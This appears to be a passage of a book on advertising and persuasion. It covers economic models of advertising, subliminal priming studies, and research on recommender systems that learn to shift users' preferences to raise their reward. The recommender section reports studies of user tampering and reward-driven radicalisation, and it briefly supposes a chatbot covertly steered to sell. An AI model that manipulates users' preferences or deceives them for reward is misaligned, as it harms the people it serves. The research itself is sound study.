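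A small example shows how an advertisement can raise what someone will pay while her utility function, the formula that turns what she has into satisfaction, stays fixed. A woman has £20 and is considering one bag of dark roast. Her satisfaction, measured in pounds, is

U = m + 4x + 2Ax − dA

where m is the money she has left, x is 1 if she buys the coffee and 0 if not, A is 1 if she has seen the advertisement and 0 if not, and d is how unpleasant she finds it.

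Suppose first that she does not mind the advertisement, so d is 0. Before she sees it, the coffee is worth £4 to her, so at a price of £5 she keeps her money and her satisfaction is 20. Seeing the advertisement changes A but leaves the formula the same, and the coffee is now worth £6 to her. She buys it, and her satisfaction rises to 21 (the £15 she has left, plus 6). Her willingness to pay has risen by half, and she is £1 better off.

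Now suppose the advertisement suggests that people who drink light roast are dull, which she finds hurtful, so d is 3. Once she has seen it, her satisfaction is 17 if she buys nothing and 18 if she buys the coffee for £5. She buys it, but her satisfaction would have been 20 if she had never seen the advertisement. She would knowingly sit through the advertisement only if it came with a programme worth at least £2 to her. Becker and Murphy thought that much television and radio advertising sells in this way, by causing anxiety, envy or guilt, and that the programmes compensate the audience.

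Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, argues that Becker and Murphy's model supports Galbraith in most respects. An advertisement that makes people discontented with what they own can raise sales just as well as one that makes the product more enjoyable. Billboards are worse, because passers-by don't get a programme in return, as television viewers do. He is right that a fixed utility function is no evidence that the advertising did the buyer any good.

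### Whether the model is testable

Callahan (2001) objects that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla now would ordinarily say that her tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker could answer that she has become better at appreciating vanilla, and Becker and Murphy could answer that she has seen an advertisement that complements it. They could explain any change in a similar way. In the coffee example, the statement "the advertisement changed her taste, so that coffee is now worth £6 to her" predicts exactly the same purchases as the formula. Bagwell makes a milder version of this criticism, arguing that the model's predictions often depend on assumptions about unobservable utility functions, so it may rule out very little.

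The best reply starts from the term 2Ax. If the advertisement makes the coffee worth £2 more, having the coffee must also make the advertisement worth £2 more. People who buy a brand should therefore be more willing to watch its commercials. A simple account in which advertising alters tastes does not require this. *Complementarities in Consumption and the Consumer Demand for Advertising* (Tuchman, Nair and Gardete, 2015) tested the prediction with records of more than 100,000 purchases and about 1.5 million exposures to television commercials, including how much of each commercial a household let play before changing the channel or switching off. Households that had recently bought more of a brand skipped fewer of its commercials, and households that had watched more of its commercials bought more of the brand.

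The study supports this view, but the evidence is fragile. A later version, *Television ad-skipping, consumption complementarities and the consumer demand for advertising*, reports a statistically significant link from purchases to viewing only when the researchers counted purchases over roughly the previous 11 to 15 days. Over shorter and longer periods, the link pointed the same way but could have been chance. The result also does not prove that tastes stayed fixed, because a woman whose taste had changed might also enjoy watching commercials for her new favourite.

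Whichever formula describes the woman in the coffee example, the advertising has changed her preference only if she would still pay £6 long after the commercials stopped. Even then, an economist could explain her willingness to pay by her memory of the commercials, without assuming that her utility function had changed.

### Vigilance and persuasion knowledge

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are far less gullible than most of us suppose. If listening to others had usually harmed the listener, he reasons, our ancestors would have evolved to stop listening, so people must have ways of filtering what they hear. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh any reasons given for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. When these checks give no clear answer, he thinks people tend to reject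 the message. Advertisers have something to sell, so advertising should work mainly when its claims are plausible or easy to check, or when people have no settled opinion.

Mercier's argument is more convincing about what people believe than about what they like. A photograph of a steaming cup contains no claim for anyone to check, and repeated exposure to a thing can make people like it more. People can also misjudge whose interests a speaker serves, as they do when a seller writes his own customer reviews.

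In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described how people learn to make this judgement. Their *persuasion knowledge model* holds that a customer draws on what she knows about the product, about the seller, and about how selling works. This last kind, her persuasion knowledge, grows with age and experience. The first time a shop assistant tells her that only two coats are left, she may take it as a useful fact. Once she recognises the remark as a tactic, she treats it as evidence about the assistant and may trust him less. Friestad and Wright did not claim that she will always resist a tactic she recognises. She may still buy the coat because she wants it.

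Knowledge of sales tactics is of little use to people too busy to apply it. In experiments that Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani published in 2000, participants considered a shop assistant who flattered a customer. When the sales motive wasn't obvious, those in the customer's position, who had their own shopping to think about, were less likely than onlookers to suspect it.

### Hwang on online advertising

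In *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020), Tim Hwang, who once worked on AI policy at Google, compared the automated market in online advertising space to the market in mortgage bonds before the crash of 2008. In both, buyers could not easily inspect what they were buying, and the intermediaries who could inspect it had good reason to keep prices high. Much of the advertising space is worthless because software rather than a person loads the page, or because the advertisement sits where nobody scrolls. Google reported in 2014 that 56 per cent of the display advertisements it measured never appeared on a screen long enough to count as viewable.

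Hwang's argument supports Doctorow's warning against taking the industry's sales talk literally. But we can't learn from unseen advertisements how strongly people respond to the ones they see. Hwang also warned that the market might collapse. It has kept growing instead, although that may only mean that advertisers are still overpaying.

### What the view predicts about AI

On this view, cheaper messages produced with AI should not make persuasion much easier, because the scarce things are attention and trust. If shops send ten times as many emails and a customer still opens five a day, each email is a tenth as likely to be opened. Mercier, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay made a similar case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown, partly because people already ignore most of the misinformation available to them.

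Trust should also limit what a chatbot can sell. Customers who learn that it earns a commission should discount its advice as they would a shop assistant's. A chatbot that compares fifty shops in a few seconds would also push prices down, as Stigler thought advertising did. But people have to recognise a sales pitch before they can discount it, and that may be hard when a chatbot has given them honest help for months before hidden instructions lead it to recommend a particular coffee. Experiments on selling by chatbot directly test whether people recognise the pitch.

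### Evidence that would count against it

If advertisements mainly inform, they should have the most effect on people who have never tried the product. The economist Daniel Ackerberg found this pattern in 2001 for a new brand of yogurt. Tuchman and colleagues, however, studied a long-established type of product and found that commercials still affected what experienced customers bought. Reminders could explain some of that effect, but they could not explain why customers who already knew the product and its price would still want it more than an unexposed group did long after the advertising had stopped.

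Mercier's argument about vigilance would be seriously weakened if people who knew a speaker was paid to persuade them, and had time to think, moved as far towards the speaker's position as people who believed the speaker was impartial. It would also be weakened if AI-written messages worked just as well on people who had years of experience with them as on people new to them.

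## The view that learning systems will change users to suit their objectives

The third view concerns influence that nobody need have planned, unlike the deliberate selling that Galbraith and his critics argued about. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a feed built to win clicks can get more of them either by finding items that a user already likes or by turning the user into someone whose clicks are easier to win. Russell thought that people with extreme political views click more predictably than moderates, and that an algorithm rewarded for clicks would therefore learn to push its users towards the extremes. He believed that this was already happening, and counted the resurgence of fascism among the results. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes content selection on social media as perhaps the clearest example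 of why people must shape technology and not let it shape them.

Later researchers have worked out when this argument holds, mostly with mathematics and computer simulations. They had to invent the simulated users' psychology, so we can learn much more about algorithms than about people from their results.

### How changing a user can raise the score

The argument assumes that what people see affects their tastes and that the system earns reward over many recommendations. Suppose a woman clicks on 40 per cent of the gardening articles in her feed and 20 per cent of the articles about a political scandal. A system that counts only the next click will show her gardening. But suppose that seeing ten articles about the scandal would make her more interested in it, so that she would click on 60 per cent of the later ones. After 20 articles, either topic would produce eight clicks. After 30, gardening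 would produce 12 and the scandal 14, and the gap would keep growing. A system trained by reinforcement learning will therefore tend to show her the scandal.

Predictability matters less here than Russell suggests, because a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but brings no reward to a system rewarded for clicks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two better reasons why some preferences are more valuable to a platform than others. A platform may have more content to satisfy them, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones.

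It is less clear that real systems gain much by changing users' preferences. They can also get more clicks by getting better at finding what people already like, which is probably easier. The extra clicks from changing someone may be too few, and come too late, for a program to detect them among the normal variation in that person's behaviour. Clicks can also rise without any change in taste, as when someone who already likes gardening discovers a new gardening channel.

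A feed can also fill with things people do not want because the system infers their preferences incorrectly. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) point out that recommenders predict clicks to identify preferences, although people can click mindlessly. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the feed on X wrongly treats outrage as interest. If so, users may get more and more outrage without their preferences changing.

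### A model in which preferences change

Engineers usually describe reinforcement learning with a *Markov decision process*, which has a set S of possible situations, a set A of actions, a rule T that gives the probability of each next situation, and a reward function R. The system searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a number of steps H, the *horizon*. R stays fixed throughout, which suits chess because the definition of a win doesn't change during the game. Using a fixed R for a recommender amounts to assuming that people's tastes are constant, as Stigler and Becker did.

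*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that a person's preferences are fixed. Its *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩. The new part, Θ, is the set of states of mind the person could be in. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function, Rθ(s, a, s′), which is how highly a person in that state would rate action a if the system took it in situation s and it led to situation s′. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of the next situation and state of mind, given the present ones and the action. The system's action can therefore change the standard by which the person judges its next action.

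A state of mind includes anything that affects the person's ratings, such as beliefs and moods as well as preferences. A man who has just had breakfast will rate the offer of a second one poorly, though his taste in breakfasts hasn't changed. Many of the changes the model describes are therefore not preference shifts.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state of mind. Bob rates the two actions as follows.

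| Bob's state of mind | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the designer scores each action by how Bob rates it at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*, and argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning roughly maximise it, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Bob starts in his natural state. If the system does nothing for H steps, it earns 10H. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it earns −100 for the first and 100 for each later one, so the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200.

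| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way, although he strongly objected at the start. The exact numbers make little difference, because even if his first rating were −1,000, influencing him would still be the best policy over thirteen or more steps.

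Someone might reply that Bob's objection should grow with the time he would spend as a conspiracy theorist, so that it always outweighs the later gains. Carroll and colleagues answer that the influenced Bob could then raise his ratings to match, and the two versions of Bob would keep trying to outweigh each other forever.

Bob's new interest disappears one step after the system stops feeding it, so the shift in his preferences is temporary. The system still gains reward from the change as long as it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also prove a result about permanent changes, for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot go back after switching. If the system can get a higher average reward per step after the switch than it could before, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the switch, however much reward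 it loses at first.

### Whose ratings should count

One apparent solution is to score the system by what Bob wanted at the start, so that it gains nothing by changing his mind. This works if he starts in his natural state. Over three steps, the system then earns 30 for doing nothing and loses 300 for showing him conspiracy theories.

But suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences. Every conspiracy theory now scores 100, whatever he later thinks of it. If he loses interest in them of his own accord, the system's best policy is to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again every few months may not help, because as long as the system keeps him in the influenced state, he will keep saying he wants to stay there.

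An assistant that scores itself by a user's initial preferences can also push the user away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that scores itself by this ambition will urge him to take up poetry. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant still urges him to continue because it still uses the ratings he gave before he tried.

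The paper compares eight objectives in all. They differ mainly in whose ratings count, and they lead to different treatment of Bob.

| Objective | How the system scores an action | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By his ratings at the time | It makes him a conspiracy theorist if the horizon is three steps or more |
| Final reward | By his ratings at the end | It makes him a conspiracy theorist, even with a horizon of one step |
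| Initial reward | By his ratings at the start | It keeps him however he started |
| Natural shifts reward | By the ratings he would have given without the system | It leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | By his ratings at the time, but it may not alter how his mind would have developed anyway | It leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | By his ratings at the time, looking only one step ahead | It leaves him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist |
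| Privileged reward | By whichever set of ratings the designer considers correct | It depends on the designer's choice |
| ParetoUD | It may act only if he would rate the results at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind | It leaves him alone |

Three of the objectives always leave Bob alone, but each has drawbacks in other cases. Natural shifts reward still pushes the unhappy poet into poetry, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition. The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid that mistake but are extremely cautious, and in most of the paper's examples the constrained objective permits only inaction. Final reward is the most permissive, since it lets a system do anything to people that they will approve of afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective.

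The same ratings can also describe influence that many people would welcome. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at −100 while she is tired, but once she has energy she rates it at +100 and is glad of the earlier one. Her ratings are identical to Bob's, so no formula that uses only the ratings can make the system nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A designer who wants both results has to decide separately which influences are acceptable.

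Russell has proposed that machines should be uncertain about people's true objectives, which would make them more deferential. This would help a system that had simply misunderstood what Bob wants. But the examples in the 2024 paper, which Russell co-wrote, assume that the system knows exactly what Bob wants in each state of mind. It cannot work out which version of Bob to defer to by learning his wishes more accurately.

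### Short horizons and hidden incentives

Many deployed recommenders optimise only for the short term. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that recommenders were traditionally designed to satisfy users' current desires, although training for long-term engagement was becoming more common. A system that optimises only for the next click has no reason to give up clicks now in order to change a user. This is a serious objection to Russell's claim that existing feeds were already radicalising people to make them click.

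But a short horizon doesn't remove every incentive to influence users. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes people trust the feed less later, so it scores best in a system that ignores later effects. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In another example from the 2024 paper, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as the benefit wears off, while inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and worse for any shorter or longer one. Engineers who change the horizon to remove the incentive for one kind of influence may therefore create an incentive for another.

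Making a system ignore the future is also surprisingly hard. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between an incentive that is *present*, because some behaviour would raise the score, and one that the learner *pursues*. A present incentive is *hidden* if the learner would not come to act on it even with unlimited training, but a change in the training method may *reveal* it.

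They tested this with a game in which a program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always scored half a point more than cooperating at the current step but lowered the score at the next step by a full point. The researchers rewarded the program only for the current step, so it should have learned to defect, and with a basic training method it did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner still trained only on immediate reward. Learners that happened to have cooperated earlier had higher scores at the time of selection, so more of them survived. With Q-learning, a different training method, the program kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even without such selection.

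Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news recommender and scored it on how accurately it predicted clicks. They assumed that people become more interested in the topic of any article at the top of their feed, and use the service more if the top articles suit them. The system could therefore improve its score by changing people's interests or by driving away people whose clicks were hard to predict. With population-based training, its accuracy improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated.

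Some drift was inevitable because the researchers had built it into the simulated users. They found that changing the training method could increase the drift even when the objective stayed the same. They tried to prevent the increase by rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had made itself. This worked well in the simple tests but poorly in the news recommender.

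Companies may select for long-term influence in a similar way without using population-based training. Suppose engineers train two versions of a feed to predict the next click, run both for a month, and keep the one that brought more people back. If one version happened to make its users more dependent on the feed, the engineers would tend to choose it.

A system may have an incentive to change users without being able to do so. In the news simulation, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training only among learners that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly. Below that accuracy, it caused less. Weak systems may therefore be harmless because they can't find the changes that would serve their objectives, in which case a feed's past behaviour would be a poor guide to that of a more capable successor.

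### A simulated political feed

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) also separates the incentive from what a system does. A recommender's reward depends on clicks, which depend partly on users' interests. It cannot observe those interests, but its recommendations can affect them. User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender could raise its reward by changing those interests. The recommender *exploits* user tampering when, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations had no effect on people's interests.

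To see whether a standard algorithm would do this, they simulated a feed that shows each user 30 political posts in a row, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Of the five kinds of user, the strongly left-wing one began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the others. The researchers assumed that posts from the opposing side make partisans more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a maximum chance of 75 per cent. They chose Q-learning because mathematicians have proved that its basic form eventually finds the best policy.

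The algorithm learned to tamper with every kind of user except centrists. For most of the first quarter of the sequence, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, although they seldom clicked on these. It then returned to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often.

A rough calculation shows why this gets more clicks. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average from a strongly left-wing user whose tastes stayed the same. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise her chance of clicking to the maximum, they would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 posts would get 16.5, a total of 17.3. As in Bob's case, the algorithm got fewer clicks early and more later, but it discovered the strategy by trial and error.

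### What the simulations assume about people

Kasirzadeh and Evans based their assumption on research into polarisation on social media, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. Krueger and colleagues made nearly the opposite assumption, that an article draws people towards its topic whether or not they already liked it. In both studies, the algorithm exploited whichever weakness the programmers had given the simulated users. Their agreement is good evidence that learning systems can find such weaknesses, but not that people have them.

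Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, combine attraction and repulsion in one equation. They represent a person's tastes and each item as arrows of length one, p and q. The product p·q, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much she likes the item. After she sees it, her new tastes point in the direction of

p + η(p·q)q

where η sets how impressionable she is. If she likes the item, her tastes move towards it, and if she dislikes it they move away.

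Suppose her liking for one item starts at 0.5, η is 0.1, and the feed shows her nothing else. Her liking rises to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. If it had started at −0.5, her dislike would have grown just as quickly. On these assumptions, a recommender can change people's tastes without planning ahead. It only has to keep showing them something they mildly like, and they will come to rate it highly.

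Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that real users tire of recommendations that are too alike. They also show that a feed could keep someone's tastes almost unchanged by showing a mixture of items whose effects on those tastes nearly cancel out. This requires knowing the person's initial tastes and having a varied enough catalogue. Experiments on real feeds are needed to establish whether tastes move this much in the first place.

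### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

If a platform could predict how a new recommender would change its users, it could reject or retrain the system before anyone used it. Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to make such predictions in 2022. They train a model on records of what a platform showed people and what they chose, and the model learns to estimate each person's preferences and how those preferences will change. It can then simulate how the same people would behave and change with a recommender that has not yet been deployed.

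The platform must also decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues treat preferences as relatively safe if they stay as they were or develop as they would if the feed showed items at random. They penalise the recommender during training if its users choose items that people with these safer preferences would have found of little value.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences to check the estimates. The simulated users drifted towards whatever preferences were convenient given what the feed offered. The researchers also made users with certain preferences behave less randomly, which created an incentive for the recommender to steer users towards those preferences. The table shows the value of the chosen items, first by users' preferences at the time and then by the two safer standards.

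| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty produced the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things they would have found worthless at the start. The short-horizon system moved users in the same direction, but less far. Adding the penalty removed most of the drift.

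These results come from direct access to the simulated users. When the researchers instead trained the recommenders on their learned model of users, the penalty still worked. However, the model overestimated the unpenalised system's combined score on the three measures, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the systems correctly, which is enough to choose between them but not to judge whether either is safe.

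Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. Few companies would voluntarily accept a loss of that size. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that real users are probably more complicated.

### Preferences about preferences

A penalty on unusual changes would also discourage some changes that people want. Someone who joins a music service to learn to enjoy opera would be badly served by a system that kept her tastes the same, or let them change only as they would if it played random songs. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, make this criticism of the 2022 method. They argue that analysing what caused a change cannot by itself separate welcome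 changes from unwelcome ones, so the system also needs to know which preferences people want to have.

Someone can enjoy a film and regret enjoying it, much as a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes, but clicks and viewing times show only the enjoyment. People may also want their tastes to change. One author dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them, because he feels he is missing out.

Bob's and Diana's ratings were identical, but knowing what they want to want would distinguish their cases. If Diana wishes she were someone who exercises, the trainer has a reason to nudge her even while she is tired. The feed should not push Bob toward conspiracy theories if he has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Knowing what people want to want would also help with lock-in, because people's views about what they ought to want tend to be more stable than their momentary preferences. A nearby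 fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users what it thinks they like and let them correct it, or ask permission before showing them something likely to change their tastes. Film classification already does something similar by warning viewers about a film's contents before they watch it. But to ask permission, the system would first have to predict the change, which researchers have so far done only with simulated users. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender might evade the safeguard by changing what people want to want, and they leave open how easy that would be.

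## Do messages below awareness change choices?

Some of the oldest experiments on persuading people concern subliminal messages, which are too brief or too faint to notice consciously. People can't weigh up a message they haven't noticed, so these messages are the clearest attempt to bypass reasoning, though it is much less clear that they influence anyone.

### Vicary's popcorn experiment

On 12 September 1957, a few months after Packard's book came out, the market researcher James Vicary held a press conference in New York. According to FAU's *Inside our brains* (2019), he showed reporters a short film about fish with an invisible Coca-Cola advertisement flashing over it, then darkened the words so they could read them. Vicary said that a cinema had flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat popcorn" at more than 45,000 people over six weeks, and that popcorn sales had risen by about 57 per cent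 and Coca-Cola sales by about 18 per cent.

Later accounts disagree about the details. Rogers (1992) puts the popcorn figure at 57.5 per cent, while other writers give 57.7. The BBC's *Does subliminal advertising actually work?* attaches the larger figure to Coca-Cola. Most accounts place the cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, but the University of Washington press release *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996) places it at a drive-in at Fort Dix. Vicary never published the study and, according to Rogers, refused to give details on the ground that they were part of a patent application.

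It is also uncertain whether Vicary ran any test. According to the BBC, the cinema's manager told a trade paper that the experiment had made no difference, which implies that there was one. Business Insider reports that the manager had never heard of Vicary, and that the cinema was too small for the audience Vicary claimed. In a 1962 interview, Vicary said that "we hadn't done any research, except what was needed for filing a patent", and that his data were "too small to be meaningful". Vokey, in *Subliminal Messages*, takes this as an admission that he made the whole thing up. His words would also fit a small trial that he wildly exaggerated, but the sales figures are worthless as evidence in either case.

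Attempts to repeat Vicary's result failed. Vokey describes a controlled test of Vicary's machine by an independent research company, which found no increase in sales of either product. In 1958 the Canadian broadcaster CBC flashed "Call Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday-night programme, and telephone calls did not increase. About 500 viewers wrote in, and none guessed the message. Almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty, probably because they had heard about Vicary's popcorn experiment.

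### Why the belief survived

Within months of Vicary's announcement, 41 per cent of Americans surveyed had heard of subliminal advertising. By the 1980s more than 80 per cent had, and roughly 70 per cent of those thought it increased sales. The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* notes that Vicary gave his 1962 interview to *Advertising Age*. Few people who had read the original headlines would have seen that trade paper. Legal bans in Britain and Australia may also have made the threat look real.

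In 1973 Wilson Bryan Key revived the idea in *Subliminal Seduction*, which claimed that advertisers hid sexual images and words in their pictures. Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, a history written for the advertising industry, recalls Key's claim that the word "sex" was visible in the ice cubes of a gin advertisement. Vokey objects that an image is not subliminal if Key and his readers can see it. Key also argued that so many companies would not use the technique unless it worked, but companies can be wrong about what works.

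Personal experience can mislead people too. By the early 1990s, Americans spent about $50 million a year on self-help tapes with messages too quiet to hear. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues had volunteers listen to commercial memory or self-esteem tapes for about a month, but put the wrong label on half the tapes. Neither kind of tape had the effect its makers claimed, yet many people believed they had improved in whatever the label promised. A satisfied customer's testimonial is therefore no evidence that the hidden message worked. In *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion*, Pratkanis (1992), who co-authored the study, compared the field to a ritual that imitates science.

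### How a subliminal priming experiment works

Priming means exposing someone to a word or image, the *prime*, that may affect how they respond to something later. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* (Bustin, Jones and colleagues, 2015) shows the usual procedure in an online experiment with the energy drink Red Bull. Participants thought they were taking a test of visual attention. A cross appeared in the middle of the screen for half a second to fix their gaze, followed by the words "Red Bull" for 33 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) and then a row of capital Qs for 300 milliseconds. The Qs were a *mask*, a second image that appears in the same place as the first and interrupts its processing. Without a mask, the first image might linger long enough for people to read it. The cycle ran 30 times while participants looked for an occasional small q.

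A control group saw "Lde Ublr", the same letters in a different order, so the flashes were equally bright and equally long for both groups, but only one group saw the brand. Afterwards everyone rated how likely they would be to order a Red Bull if they had to stay up late. The average was 3.41 out of 7 in the Red Bull group and 2.57 in the control group.

The researchers must then establish that nobody saw the word. Vokey distinguishes two thresholds. Below the *subjective threshold*, people feel that they are only guessing. Below the lower *objective threshold*, their guesses are no better than chance. Between the two, people can guess more accurately than they think, which psychologists have known since the 1880s. Vokey finds no convincing evidence that anything below the objective threshold has any effect.

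A weak test of awareness can make the effect of visible messages look subliminal. Suppose 30 people see flashes of a brand name, and half of them would have chosen that brand anyway. Six glimpse the name and all choose the brand, while the other 24 split evenly. The brand gets 18 choices instead of 15, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent that comes entirely from people who saw something. If the experimenter only asks whether they noticed a word, the six may say no because they are unsure. A better test flashes the name many more times and makes people choose between two possible answers each time. The six would be right nearly every time, so the group would average about 60 per cent correct instead of the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

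Bustin and colleagues checked for awareness only by asking people what they had seen, and removed the seven who reported the brand name. They acknowledge that other participants may have been partly aware of it, and that they could not control the timing on participants' own computers. *Subliminal Priming* (Elgendi, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that some people can detect faces shown for 33 milliseconds.

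### Lipton Ice and thirst

Most recent work on subliminal advertising follows *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (Karremans, Stroebe and Claus, 2006). In the first study, 61 participants did a visual task during which the screen flashed either "Lipton Ice" or the scrambled "Npeic Tol" 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each. They then chose between Lipton Ice and a common brand of mineral water, and said how thirsty they were. Thirstier people were more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only in the group shown its name. In a second study, the researchers made half the participants thirsty with a salty sweet, and again the flashes affected only thirsty people.

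The thirsty participants in these studies already wanted a drink, so the flashes didn't create a new want. They apparently affected which drink came to mind. The awareness check was also fairly weak, because the researchers asked a separate group to report the word. Someone who saw only the first few letters could be unable to report the word and still recognise the brand on the menu.

*The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain* (Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues, 2009) corrected this weakness. Participants played a computer game and could eat dextrose pills, which people take to improve concentration, from two bowls with different invented logos. One logo flashed in the game for 10 milliseconds at a time. Tired players ate more pills from the bowl with that logo, while rested players ate about the same number from each. Afterwards, every player had 50 attempts to tell which logo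 had flashed, and on average they did no better than chance.

This is probably the best evidence that a subliminal advertisement can change behaviour, because people ate the product and the researchers tested each person's awareness. But the analysis included only 61 people, and the pills were free and within reach. The researchers also measured tiredness rather than causing it, so the tired players may have differed from the rested ones in other ways.

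### Delay, warnings and failed replications

An advertiser needs the effect of a subliminal message to last until the customer reaches a shop. Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, found that subliminally flashed brand names influenced thirsty people's choices in a simulated store. When they repeated the study with 15 minutes between the flashes and the choice, the effect disappeared.

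Laboratory studies of simpler responses usually find much shorter effects. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, write that most researchers expect unconscious influences to fade within a few hundred milliseconds. Their participants recognised a brand's name 26 milliseconds faster if they had barely glimpsed its logo five seconds earlier. Five seconds is long by the field's standards, but recognising a name slightly faster does not show that someone wants the product more.

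A warning can also remove the effect. *Given a warning, we can shield ourselves from subliminal messages* (Jarrett, 2013) reports an experiment in which Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues flashed the name of a soft drink at students for 17 milliseconds. Thirsty students tended to choose that drink, unless the researchers had told them about the subliminal messages. In a second study, the warning worked just as well when it came after the flashes. A warning that late could not have stopped people from processing the name, so it must have affected how they chose. Verwijmeren and colleagues think it made people more cautious about relying on the first brand that came to mind. It may also have made them avoid the drink they thought the experimenters were promoting.

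The BBC tried the Lipton experiment outside the laboratory with advice from Wolfgang Stroebe, one of the original researchers. It gave 98 members of a radio audience salty crisps and showed them a three-minute clip from a television drama. Half of them saw a version in which "Lipton" flashed for 10 milliseconds every five seconds. The flashes had no significant effect on which drink people took, although many participants said they weren't thirsty.

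A larger replication dealt with that problem. Huestegge presented two experiments, titled *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, at a conference in Regensburg in 2024. The first, with 230 people, compared high and low thirst, and some of its results suggested that the flashes might affect choices. The second found no effect, even though all 146 participants were made as thirsty as possible, which should have made an effect most likely.

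### How small the average effect is

In an early meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, the average effect of subliminal advertising on choice was about r = 0.06, according to Bustin and colleagues. The r is the correlation between receiving the message and choosing the product, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of all participants choose the product, an r of 0.06 means that 53 per cent of those who received the message chose it, compared with 47 per cent of those who did not. A gain of that size would be valuable to a soft-drink company if it were real and lasted until people reached the shop.

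Small experiments cannot reliably detect a correlation of 0.06. A study would need about 2,200 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of finding it. With 61 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so if the true correlation is 0.06, any significant result exaggerates it at least fourfold. Huestegge's second experiment was also too small to rule out an effect of 0.06, though it is evidence against a large one.

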